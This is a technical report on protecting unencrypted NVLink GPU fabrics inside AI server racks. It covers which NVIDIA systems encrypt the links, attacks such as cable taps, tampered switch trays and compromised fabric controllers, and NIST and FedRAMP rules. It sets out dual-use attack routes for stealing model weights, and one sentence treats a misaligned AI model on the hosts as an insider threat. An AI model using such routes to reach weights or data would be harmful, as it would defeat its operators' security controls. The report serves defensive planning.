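# Physical and Network Segmentation Controls for Unencrypted GPU Fabrics Inside the Rack

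## What scale-up fabrics carry and which of them are encrypted

Physical and network segmentation controls protect data by limiting who can reach a machine and which machines can communicate with one another. In AI data centres, they guard in particular the scale-up fabric, the network of very fast links that joins graphics processing units (GPUs) within a single server or rack. GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, builds its scale-up fabric from NVLink links and NVSwitch chips, each of which connects many of those links.

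Many current systems send data across scale-up links unencrypted. Someone who tapped a link could in principle read parts of the model or of a user's data. Operators therefore rely on locked rooms, closed racks, restricted management access and partitions, which are switch settings that let a group of GPUs communicate only with one another. Some security specialists accept a controlled perimeter in place of encryption, some want the links encrypted, and others hold that a cluster training the most capable models needs both.

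### Why one model occupies many GPUs

A large model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and there are usually too many of them to fit on one chip. NVIDIA tested its B300 GPU in 2026 with Qwen 3.5, whose 397 billion weights take up roughly 400 gigabytes at one byte each. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to *Secure AI*, a product page from the server maker Supermicro. Running the model takes further memory for the intermediate state of each conversation. Training takes several times more, because the GPUs must also hold a correction for every weight and the running averages that smooth those corrections. Developers therefore split the model across GPUs, which must constantly exchange partial results.

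Two networks carry these exchanges. The scale-out network, normally Ethernet or InfiniBand (a standard common in supercomputers), joins servers and racks into clusters of thousands to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The scale-up fabric connects far fewer GPUs but lets them work almost as one machine. NVIDIA says in its description of NVLink that this fabric carries most of the delay-sensitive traffic in modern AI, since a slow link between GPUs can cancel the gain from using more of them.

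A GPU in one of NVIDIA's current racks, the GB300 NVL72, can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink. Its scale-out connection, which NVIDIA rates at 800 gigabits per second, carries 100 gigabytes per second, one-ninth as much. Both figures double in the next generation, Rubin, so the ratio stays the same.

### Inside an NVL72 rack

NVL72 is NVIDIA's name for a rack whose 72 GPUs form one NVLink domain, so any GPU can reach any other over NVLink. The GB200 and GB300 versions use Blackwell GPUs, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 follows them.

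The rack is a stack of trays. According to NVIDIA, the GB200 version has 18 compute trays, each with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed work to the GPUs. Nine switch trays hold the NVSwitch chips. Both kinds of tray plug into cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack, and these cartridges are the physical fabric. In the Rubin version, they contain about 5,000 cables. Traffic between two GPUs goes out through the back of the tray, through a switch chip and back along another cable, even when the GPUs sit side by side. NVIDIA also plans domains of up to 1,152 GPUs, which would not fit in one rack.

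According to NVIDIA's technical account of the Rubin platform, each Blackwell GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, and each Rubin GPU has 3.6. VentureBeat rounds the totals for a 72-GPU rack to 130 terabytes per second for the GB300 and 260 for Rubin. Any hardware that encrypts the fabric has to keep up with those rates.

The switches also do some of the arithmetic. SHARP, a switch feature, lets them add up numbers from many GPUs and send back the total, which NVIDIA says can cut the traffic of that operation by up to half. A switch can only add numbers it can read, so the data exists unencrypted inside the switch trays even if it is encrypted on the cables.

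Other connections leave the trays separately. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, a reference design for the GB300 rack, has three kinds:

| Network | Connections per compute tray | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Four network cards, 800 Gb/s each | Scale-out traffic between GPUs in different trays and racks |
| Converged | Two ports, 400 Gb/s each | Storage, users and everyday administration |
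| Out-of-band management | Three ports, 1 Gb/s each | Control of the hardware itself |

The last of these is slow, and no model data needs to cross it. But it connects to the switches' management ports and to the baseboard management controllers, small separate computers that technicians use to switch a machine on or off, inspect it and update its firmware. These controllers and networks, with the software that configures the fabric, make up the management plane. In small clusters, NVIDIA runs the compute and converged networks over the same physical switches and separates them by configuration. NVLink shares no cables with any of the three networks.

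### What the GPUs send one another

The data an eavesdropper could find on the fabric depends on how the developer has divided the model. Three ways of dividing it account for much of the traffic, and large systems combine them.

Tensor parallelism divides the individual weight matrices. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies an input X by a matrix of weights W. With two GPUs, the developer cuts W into an upper half W₁ and a lower half W₂, and cuts the columns of X to match, so that

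XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂.

Each GPU computes one of the two products. The GPUs then add their results in an operation called an all-reduce, which gives each GPU the total. The weights stay in place, and the partial results that cross the fabric are activations, the intermediate values that the model computes from its input. The GPUs perform all-reduces repeatedly as the input passes through the layers, so developers try to keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain. In training, the GPUs also exchange gradients, which they use to calculate the correction to each weight.

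Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the experts sit on different GPUs. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the GPUs send each token's activations to its chosen experts, then gather the results, restore the original order and pass them on. Every GPU may need to send data to every other GPU at once, in bursts that are hard to predict. The traffic is again mostly activations, along with a record of which token went to which expert.

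Fully sharded data parallelism, used mainly in training, sends the weights themselves. Each GPU works on different training examples but permanently stores only a slice, or shard, of the weights. Before computing a layer, the GPUs send one another their slices of it, so that each briefly holds the whole layer, and afterwards they discard the slices they received. During the backward pass, they sum their gradients, and each keeps only the part for its own slice. Over a single pass, every GPU receives all of the model that it does not already store. At 900 gigabytes per second, the 400 gigabytes in the Qwen example would arrive in under half a second.

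The choice of method matters for security because the methods expose different data. Under full sharding, a complete recording of one GPU's incoming traffic contains nearly the entire model. Under tensor or expert parallelism, it contains data derived from the users' text or the training data, and an attacker would have to infer the weights. Sharded training often extends beyond the rack, in which case the weights also cross the scale-out network. The ConnectX-9 network cards in Rubin racks can encrypt traffic between GPUs on that network using standard protocols. NVIDIA describes this as securing "GPU-to-GPU communications", which is easy to misread because it refers to Ethernet traffic, not NVLink.

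### Encryption in transit, confidential computing and attestation

Encryption in transit means encrypting data while it crosses a link, so that a listener cannot read it. The usual methods also attach a check value to each message, which lets the receiver detect tampering. Link encryption means that the chips at the two ends of a scale-up link do this work in hardware.

Confidential computing runs work in a hardware-protected environment that the machine's operator cannot read, even with full administrative rights. On NVIDIA systems, that environment has usually been a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates, with one or more GPUs assigned to it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the CPU requirement as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which isolate virtual machines in this way.

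Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that shows which device, firmware and settings are running. Each GPU signs a description of its state with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into it at manufacture, and a verifier compares the description with known good values. The customer releases secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts the model, only after this check passes.

A product can support confidential computing and attestation and still send unencrypted data over NVLink, so the words "confidential computing" on a data sheet do not mean that the scale-up fabric is encrypted.

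### Which NVIDIA systems encrypt NVLink

The table gives the position in December 2026. HGX is NVIDIA's name for the eight-GPU assembly that other companies build into servers.

| System | Relevant mode | NVLink traffic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Protected PCIe | Unencrypted | Shipping; documented in August 2025 |
| HGX B200 (Blackwell) | Multi-GPU confidential computing | Encrypted when the mode is on | Shipping; absent from the August 2025 release, working with the later 590 driver |
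| HGX B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Multi-GPU confidential computing | Encrypted when the mode is on | Shipping; NVIDIA's tests used a driver from April 2026 |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | None found in NVIDIA's documents | Very probably unencrypted | Racks shipping, with no documented NVLink encryption |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rack-scale confidential computing | Encrypted across all 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA | Announced January 2026; no date found for the encrypted mode |

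On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU, which travels over PCIe, but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. When NVIDIA released the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Hopper also has a single-GPU mode, but it allows no traffic between GPUs, so there is no NVLink traffic to encrypt.

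NVLink encryption on the B200 was described before it worked. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper (version of 14 August 2025) describes a Blackwell mode that encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs, but release notes from the same month list B200 support for confidential computing on only one GPU at a time (NVIDIA, 2025). An operations guide from that autumn still covered only the single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe (NVIDIA, 2025). In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who had switched on the eight-GPU configuration found that NVLink did not show up, and was told that support would come in a later release. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the hardware list for its confidential containers, now includes multi-GPU B200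 configurations.

NVIDIA says that the B300 has the same capability, and its 2026 tests support this. The Qwen model was too large for one B300, so the test with confidential computing on must have used several. The driver dates from 28 April 2026, according to its release notes, NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026).

NVIDIA does not appear to have stated outright that NVLink traffic in the GB200 and GB300 racks is unencrypted, so that conclusion relies more on inference. The best evidence concerns the CPU. NVIDIA's documented NVLink encryption for Blackwell works inside a confidential virtual machine with at most eight GPUs and an Intel or AMD processor, while these racks have 72 GPUs and NVIDIA's own Grace processor. In a comparison of its two CPUs, NVIDIA marks confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and as supported for its successor, Vera. According to a reply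 in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA fixed the design of Grace before Arm, whose processor architecture it uses, had finished its standard for confidential computing. NVIDIA also presents Rubin as its first rack-scale protected environment, which suggests that the GB200 and GB300 do not provide one.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The *Supported Platforms* list omits both racks, but it also omits the B300. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists the GB300 NVL72 as "bare metal only", meaning without virtual machines. That rules out the documented Blackwell mode but not all confidential computing, because NVIDIA now also describes a bare-metal version for AI companies that control their own dedicated machines.

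Two sources suggest that the rack-scale systems may support confidential computing. Supermicro's page presents the GB300 NVL72 alongside the HGX B300 as a platform for it. In another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a customer asked whether the lack of support on a small Grace Blackwell desktop machine extended to the GB200, and was told that it applied only to the small machine. Neither source describes a mode that encrypts NVLink across a rack or names a driver that provides one. The GPUs in these racks are closely related to those in the HGX servers and may well contain the same encryption hardware, but without a documented way to turn it on, an operator should plan as though the fabric is unencrypted.

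Vera Rubin is meant to close this gap. NVIDIA describes, in the present tense, a single security domain that spans 72 GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. But the *Supported Platforms* list does not yet include Rubin. The B200 also gives reason for caution, because its encryption appeared in a white paper months before customers could use it. A buyer who depends on the feature should ask which driver and firmware versions enable it.

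Even where support has shipped, encryption is a setting that the operator has to choose, and for confidential containers the operator must apply it to every GPU in the server. NVIDIA ran its B300 tests with confidential computing both on and off, and both are normal ways to run the machine. One practical reason to leave it off is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Large training clusters depend on this feature to move data between servers, but the autumn 2025 operations guide listed it among those that the confidential modes did not support. A customer can therefore learn from a model number only that encryption may be possible, and needs an attestation report from the running machine to find out whether it is on.

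## Who could read or alter traffic inside a rack

When NVLink traffic crosses a rack unencrypted, its safety depends on who can reach the cables, the switches and the software that controls them. An attacker could compromise the traffic's secrecy by reading it, its integrity by changing it, or its availability by blocking it. Changing gradients, for example, could spoil a training run. Blocking traffic can cut off GPUs, and because the GPUs in a rack often work on a single job, losing a few can hold up the rest.

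### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts to sort attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It matches each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

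| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Some measures that bear on the fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guarded data centres; no weights sent over public or unencrypted channels |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices; an insider-threat programme |
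| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | No personal devices near the weights; confidential computing where available |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation; supervised access for everyone |

SL2 prohibits unencrypted channels, but RAND's summary of that level does not mention links inside a machine, and confidential computing appears only at SL4. An operator could therefore read the rule as covering NVLink or as excluding it. RAND also wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

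RAND estimated how likely each category of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 methods. These estimates help place the attacks below, but RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 defences, so the chances against a guarded data centre should be lower. It considered only the theft of weights, not sabotage. Its experts disagreed much more about wiretaps, physical break-ins and supply chains than about ordinary hacking. None of the 38 methods is specific to NVLink, so each placement is a judgement based on the nearest match.

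### Taps and tampered hardware

The most direct attack is to tap the copper that carries the traffic. An attacker could place the tap on a cable at the back of the rack, on the backplane (the connectors and wiring behind the trays) or on a circuit board inside a tray. This takes time at the rack and probably requires opening a tray or detaching a cable cartridge. A passive tap copies the signal, so it threatens only secrecy. An interposer, a device placed between two components, receives the signal and sends it on, so it could also change or drop data.

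Engineers commonly attach analysers to PCIe connections to debug new chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the same equipment could record a customer's data. NVLink signals are faster and harder to copy. RAND puts the chance of a successful wiretap at 20–40% for OC3, 60–80% for OC4 and over 80% for OC5, but that category also covers microphones and ordinary telephone lines. Its figures for breaking into physically protected hardware may be a better guide: no more than 20% for OC3, 20–40% for OC4 and 40–60% for OC5. On either set of figures, a tap inside a rack mainly concerns operators who expect a state to target them.

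A tampered switch tray would expose much more traffic than a tap on one cable. An NVL72 rack has 18 switch chips, two to a tray, and every GPU has a link to each chip, so each tray handles about a ninth of the rack's NVLink traffic. A tampered tray could copy, change or block that traffic. An attacker could swap the tray on site, alter it in the factory or during shipping, or load malicious firmware onto it. A tampered compute tray reaches only four GPUs directly, but it sits at the end of the link, where data must be readable for the GPUs to use it.

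RAND gives attacks through an organisation's equipment and services a 60–80% chance of success at OC3 and over 80% above that. This category is also broad, since it includes office software and air conditioning. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), separates hardware from software and finds that compromising hardware is much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. A crime syndicate might plant malicious firmware, but building an altered switch tray that still works in the rack probably takes an OC4 attacker.

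### Attacks through software

The fabric controller, the software that configures the switches and sets the partitions, typically runs on one of the switches in current NVL72 racks. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows an administrator logging in to that switch over the network, deleting the default partition and splitting the rack into two partitions. An attacker with the same access could do this remotely. NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs, so the immediate threat is to availability. The attacker could also move a GPU they control into a victim's partition. This would remove the barrier between that GPU and the victim's GPUs and make further attacks on secrecy and integrity possible, though it would not in itself give the attacker a copy of the victim's traffic.

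Operators normally keep the management network away from the internet, so the attacker first needs a foothold inside or a stolen password, and can then exploit software flaws. In August 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed vulnerable versions of NVOS, the operating system on NVLink switches. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) names the GB300 version among the affected products. Operators therefore have to patch switches as they would servers, though these listings do not mean that anyone could take over a fabric. RAND gives even an OC1 attacker a 40–60% chance of exploiting software that the owner has not updated. Against a patched and isolated management network, OC3 is a more realistic minimum.

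Another tenant (a second customer with GPUs in the same NVLink domain) does not need to break in. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, an NVL72 rack starts out as a single partition in which all 72 GPUs can potentially communicate. Whether one tenant could read or change another's data in that state depends on other software barriers, such as the job scheduler. NVIDIA says these barriers are often enough. A tenant might also attack the tools that set the partitions. In the system that NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes, the operator connects the fabric controller and tenants assign their own GPUs to partitions, so a bug in the partitioning software could let a tenant reach beyond their own machines.

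How capable an attacker must be depends on how well the operator has separated the tenants. RAND gives OC1 and OC2 attackers a 20–40% chance of finding a useful configuration mistake, so an OC2 attacker could be able to read or alter traffic in a shared rack without partitions. Getting past a correctly configured partition would take an unknown flaw or a side channel, in which one tenant infers another's activity from clues such as timing. OC3 or OC4 attackers are more likely to do that.

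A compromised host is a compute tray whose operating system the attacker controls. The attacker might get in through a flaw in the AI software, a stolen password or the tray's baseboard management controller, which Nertney and Mandakolathur say can give full access to a machine. RAND estimates an intruder's chance of widening their access at 40–60% for OC2 and over 80% for OC3, so this is one of the easier attacks on the list.

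It is also one of the most damaging, because the attacker does not need to tap anything. Unless confidential computing protects the tray's GPUs, they hold the data in readable form, and the attacker can copy it, change it or stop the job. The compute trays in these racks can also share GPU memory, as NVIDIA explains, so the attacker may be able to reach data on other trays in the same partition.

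The damage can spread beyond NVLink. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns that a rogue machine able to connect to a supercomputer's shared file system would control all the data there and could forge packets on the fast network. The warning concerns networks such as InfiniBand, and every compute tray in an NVL72 rack connects to a network of this kind as well as to NVLink.

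### Insiders and maintenance workers

An insider can use any of these routes and starts with some of the access an outsider would have to gain. A network administrator may already have the password to the fabric controller, and a technician who replaces cable cartridges has a reason to be behind the rack with tools. Even a cleaner may have enough access. RAND describes how attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke loggers at a London branch of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

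RAND puts insiders at OC3 and explicitly excludes them from the threats an SL2 system should stop. It estimates that OC3 and OC4 attackers have a 60–80% chance of gaining useful help through bribery, and that OC5 attackers have more than an 80% chance. A state can therefore use an insider with modest skills to install very advanced equipment that someone else designed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also treats a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider. Such a model could not install a tap, but it might already be running on the hosts.

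### How much one link would reveal

A simple example shows what these attackers could collect. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters of one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes in total, and the developer shards it evenly over the 72 GPUs of a GB300 rack. Each GPU stores 1,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 13.9 gigabytes. In a full weight gather, each GPU receives everything it does not already hold:

1,000 − 13.9 ≈ 986 gigabytes.

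At 900 gigabytes per second, that takes about 1.1 seconds. Each GPU has 18 NVLink links, so if the traffic spreads evenly, one link carries

986 ÷ 18 ≈ 55 gigabytes.

A real job would take longer because the GPUs gather the weights one layer at a time, but the amount of data would be the same.

A perfect tap on one link would thus capture about 5.5% of the model in a single pass, in scattered pieces that the attacker would have to put in order. Waiting for more passes might not help, because if the system always sends the same pieces over the same link, the tap captures the same 5.5% each time, with slightly different values as training goes on. RAND leaves open whether part of a model's weights would be useful to a thief.

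The data a tap captures also depends on the direction of the tapped wires. The 55 gigabytes arrive on the incoming wires. If each GPU sends its shard directly to the others, the outgoing wires carry only pieces of that GPU's own 13.9 gigabytes, repeated for each recipient.

The other attacks yield more. About 110 of the 986 gigabytes bound for each GPU would pass through a tampered switch tray. If different GPUs received different pieces through that tray, the attacker could assemble more than a ninth of the model. An attacker on a compromised host could copy the entire model, layer by layer as it arrived, because each of the host's four GPUs receives all of it in the normal course of the job.

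Under tensor and expert parallelism, the links carry activations instead. If the model represents each token as 16,000 two-byte numbers, one exchange involves about 32 kilobytes per token, or 32 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. An eavesdropper who knew the model could try to reconstruct the user's text from the activations, so the traffic is sensitive even though it contains no weights.

Working out the weights from activations is much harder. An attacker who saw both the input X and the output XW of a single matrix multiplication for enough tokens could solve for W. But the GPUs usually perform several operations between exchanges, some of them nonlinear, so the traffic does not provide such pairs. Weights may still cross the fabric when, for example, an operator loads the model by copying it from one GPU to the rest, or moves experts between GPUs to balance the load.

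The same rack could expose most of a model during sharded training, but mainly users' data when it later serves that model. An operator therefore has to assess the risk of each job separately, including how the weights first reach the GPUs.

### Which controls address which attacks

Physical controls, such as locked racks, escorts and inspections, keep people and devices away from the hardware. They do little to stop an attacker who arrives over the network. Partitions help against other tenants and contain a compromised host, but they do not protect traffic from the switches and controller that enforce them.

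Link encryption makes a tap useless for reading traffic, and its check values expose tampering. In the scheme that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe for data entering and leaving a GPU, the receiver also counts messages, so an attacker cannot replay a recorded one. Encryption cannot stop someone from unplugging a cable, and NVIDIA says its confidential modes do not cover denial of service or "sophisticated physical attacks". Encryption also does not help if the attacker controls a machine that holds the keys. How well it protects against a tampered switch depends on whether the switch can decrypt the traffic, which it must do to add up numbers for the GPUs.

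The table shows what each control can do in principle if the operator has set it up correctly. The attacker column gives the lowest category of attacker likely to succeed.

| Attack | Likely attacker | Main threat | Physical controls | Partitions | Link encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on a cable, backplane or board | OC4 | Secrecy; also integrity and availability with an interposer | Yes | No | Yes, except for availability |
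| Tampered switch tray | OC4; perhaps OC3 through firmware | All three | Partly: not if the tampering came before delivery | No | Partly: only if the switch cannot decrypt |
| Tampered compute tray | OC4; perhaps OC3 through firmware | All three | Partly: not if the tampering came before delivery | Partly: limits the spread | No |
| Compromised fabric controller | OC3; OC2 if exposed and unpatched | Availability first; then secrecy and integrity | No, if the attack is remote | No | Partly: protects data if the controller has no keys |
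| Another tenant | OC2 without partitions; OC3 or OC4 with them | Secrecy and integrity | No | Yes, apart from flaws and side channels | Partly: only if tenants have separate keys |
| Compromised host | OC2 or OC3 | All three | No, if the attack is remote | Partly: limits the spread | No |
| Insider or maintenance worker | OC3 | All three | Partly: less so for people with authorised access | Partly: not against fabric administrators | Partly: stops taps, not misuse of authorised access |

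## The view that a controlled perimeter can replace encryption

Link encryption mainly protects against taps, and tapping a link inside a rack takes a state's resources or an insider's access. Some security specialists conclude that an operator that keeps intruders away from the links can leave them unencrypted. Supercomputer centres have long taken this approach, and US government standards allow it under certain conditions. NVIDIA relied on similar reasoning when it left NVLink unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode.

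### Why a perimeter might be enough

In an NVL72 rack, every NVLink cable begins and ends in the same cabinet, and the cabinet normally stands in a guarded room. NVLink is non-routable, so no computer outside the fabric can address a packet to it. A remote attacker therefore has to take over a compute tray or the fabric controller. Encrypting the cables would not usually keep data secret from someone who controls a tray.

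A perimeter's locks and guards protect the memory, disks and switch trays as well as the cables. They also make it harder to unplug something, which encryption cannot prevent. An operator needs these protections whether or not it encrypts the fabric. If the operator does not expect a state to target it, adding encryption may reduce its risk only slightly.

Encryption has also cost speed. In the simplest scheme for supercomputers, which *CryptMPI* (2020) describes, the sender encrypts a whole message and transmits it, and the receiver then decrypts it. For a message of m bytes, a link that carries b bytes per second and a processor that encrypts or decrypts e bytes per second, the total time is

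m/e + m/b + m/e.

If the processor is exactly as fast as the link, an encrypted message takes three times as long as an unencrypted one. Better designs encrypt one piece of a message while sending another, and dedicated hardware can hide most of the delay if it is as fast as the link.

### What NIST's catalogue of controls requires

US federal agencies choose their safeguards, or controls, from SP 800-53, a catalogue that NIST maintains. Each control has a code, and a number in brackets marks an enhancement, a more specific addition to the control. Three entries directly concern unencrypted links. The wording below follows *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, which reproduces this part of the catalogue and comes from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use.

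| Control | Requirement | What it would mean for NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| SC-8 | Protect the confidentiality or integrity of transmitted information, or both | Some safeguard against reading or changing the traffic |
| SC-8(1) | Use cryptography to prevent disclosure, detect changes, or both | Link encryption |
| SC-8(5) | Use a protected distribution system for the same purposes | Specially protected cabling |

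NIST's commentary on SC-8, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, allows either physical or logical protection. It defines a protected distribution system as a copper or fibre-optic system with enough electromagnetic, acoustic, electrical and physical safeguards to carry classified information unencrypted. The US government's use of such systems is a strong precedent for the perimeter view, but a locked rack door would not meet this demanding standard.

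The catalogue has moved towards encryption. STIG Viewer shows that in Revision 4, the previous edition, SC-8(1) was titled "Cryptographic or Alternate Physical Protection". The commentary on SC-8, which Tenable's *Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity* reproduces, contained a warning about communication paths "outside the physical protection of a controlled boundary". An operator could easily infer that paths inside such a boundary were safe.

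Revision 5 limits SC-8(1) to cryptography and puts the physical alternative in SC-8(5). Unlike SC-8(1), two neighbouring enhancements, on message headers and traffic patterns, still exempt links with other physical protection. NIST's moderate baseline, the set of controls it recommends for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm, includes SC-8 and SC-8(1) but not SC-8(5). An operator that follows this baseline but leaves a link unencrypted therefore has to justify the departure.

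### How FedRAMP has treated physical protection

FedRAMP's earlier guidance, copied in Cloudaware's *SC-8 Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity (L)(M)(H)*, let a cloud provider protect each flow of data by cryptography, by physical means or by a combination. But FedRAMP "strongly encouraged" providers to choose encryption in its note on the cryptographic option, copied in Cloudaware's *SC-8(1) Cryptographic Protection (L)(M)(H)*.

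FedRAMP accepted a physical perimeter in place of encryption only if the perimeter was stronger than usual. A provider that chose physical protection had to keep the data inside a controlled access area or send it through a hardened or alarmed distribution system with both ends in such areas. NVLink cables in an NVL72 rack never leave the rack, so they would not have needed such a system if the room qualified as a controlled access area. For the room to qualify, the provider had to add seven physical controls, covering measures such as escorts, guards and video surveillance, none of which are in NIST's moderate baseline.

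It is less clear whether these rules covered NVLink. FedRAMP applied them to all data in transit and gave traffic between "compute instances" as an example. An NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, each with its own operating system, so NVLink traffic between trays appears to fit that example. The GPUs in an eight-GPU HGX server all belong to one machine, so an assessor might regard NVLink there as internal wiring. A provider would need to settle this with its assessor before claiming that either system complied.

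In 2026 FedRAMP withdrew its guidance on when physical protection is enough. *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that FedRAMP was removing nearly all of its own additions to NIST's controls. The current rules include SC-8 and SC-8(1) in three of the four certification classes and SC-8(5) in none.

FedRAMP was objecting to old government-specific rules in general, not to physical protection. It thought those rules suited commercial clouds badly and encouraged providers to do only the minimum. Providers now set most of the details themselves and record their decisions for agencies to review. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* also relaxes an expectation about encryption. Providers need government-validated cryptography only for sensitive data, and FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal data is sensitive.

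Providers certified under the existing system must adopt the new approach at their first independent assessment completed after 1 January 2027. After that, a provider that leaves NVLink unencrypted can still cite NIST's commentary, which accepts physical means, but can no longer cite a FedRAMP rule that accepts them. It must also explain to each agency why it does not meet SC-8(1).

### NIST's guidance for supercomputers

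NIST has also written guidance for high-performance computing, a category that includes large AI training clusters. In SP 800-223, its 2024 description of these systems, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues divide a system into four zones:

- the access zone, where users log in and move data in and out;
- the computing zone, where jobs run on machines joined by fast networks;
- the data storage zone;
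- the management zone, from which administrators configure everything else.

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. The management networks stay within the system's perimeter, and administrators must pass extra checks to reach them. In a GPU cluster, NVLink belongs to the computing zone and the fabric controller to the management zone, even though the controller may run on a switch in the same rack as the GPUs.

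*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the May 2025 draft of SP 800-234, adapts the general catalogue of security controls to HPC systems. It contains 288 controls and adds specific guidance or discussion to 60 of them. On SC-8, it says that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time" and that compensating controls, which are safeguards accepted in place of the required one, may be used instead. Its example is a private, non-routable network for jobs that use the Message Passing Interface, the usual way for programs on a supercomputer to exchange data. The draft makes a similar allowance under SC-8(1), but only for internal traffic, so external connections still need encryption.

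NVLink fits the draft's description of a private, non-routable network, though the draft does not name it. The allowance applies only where encryption is impractical, and the draft adds that better hardware and software may make internal encryption feasible. Operators of GB300 NVL72 racks can reasonably call it impractical because they have no documented way to encrypt NVLink. B300 servers already support NVLink encryption, so their operators would need to show that the loss of speed or features is too great.

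A non-routable network also keeps out only remote attackers, so the operator needs other controls to stop someone standing at the rack. The moderate baseline covers physical access to the site and to transmission lines inside it, but the draft, unlike FedRAMP's old rule, does not strengthen those controls to make up for the missing encryption.

Elsewhere, the draft restricts access inside the perimeter. Users may reach only the machines the job scheduler assigns to them, and administrators should use separate networks from users. But the draft also relaxes other controls there. Once someone has logged in with multi-factor authentication, connections between machines may go without it, and the computing zone is among the lowest priorities for detailed logging. These are sensible concessions to speed, but they mean an intruder who gets inside may face fewer checks and leave fewer traces.

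NIST announced the final version of its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* on 4 May 2026 (NIST, 2026). Like the draft, the final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) starts from the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls. The encryption wording above comes from the 2025 draft, and an operator should check it against the final text before citing it to an auditor.

The moderate baseline limits what the overlay can justify. It suits a wide range of research systems, but the theft of a frontier model's weights could do more than moderate harm, and an operator that thinks so should start from a stricter baseline. According to the draft, a system with several tenants may also need its own overlay. NIST's guidance does not automatically apply to national security systems, and private companies can choose whether to follow it.

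Yang Guo, NIST's lead author on both publications, said that efficient encryption and zoning can both improve the security of these systems without hurting performance, according to GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit*. Guo does not present zones as a reason to avoid encryption.

### Why NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for Hopper in 2023 with the single-GPU mode. An 80-gigabyte H100 could hold about a fifth of the 400-gigabyte Qwen model, so customers with large models had to wait for Protected PCIe mode. A reply in the developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* says NVIDIA designed the mode to meet customer demand, with an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". NVIDIA's announcement of the mode was less frank, telling customers that they did not need to make such a trade-off.

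The mode encrypts only the link between CPU and GPU. The CPU places encrypted data in a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory from which the GPU collects and decrypts it. The GPU then exchanges unencrypted data with other GPUs over NVLink.

Leaving NVLink traffic unencrypted makes sense if the attacker controls the host's software but cannot touch the hardware. Data moving between the CPU and a GPU passes through memory that the cloud provider's software could read, while NVLink data stays among GPUs and switches that all belong to the customer's virtual machine. The customer can check the configuration of those GPUs and switches through attestation. NVIDIA does not support sharing the fabric between customers in this mode, so no other customer can use part of it. NVIDIA has in effect drawn a perimeter around the inside of the server, and the main remaining way to read NVLink traffic is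 to physically tap it.

In the forum thread, a customer asked whether a physical attack could compromise that traffic. The reply confirmed that it could, then gave three practical obstacles:

1. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain an analyser that can decode it.
2. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert the analyser.
3. The modification might slow the link or corrupt data, and the customer might notice.

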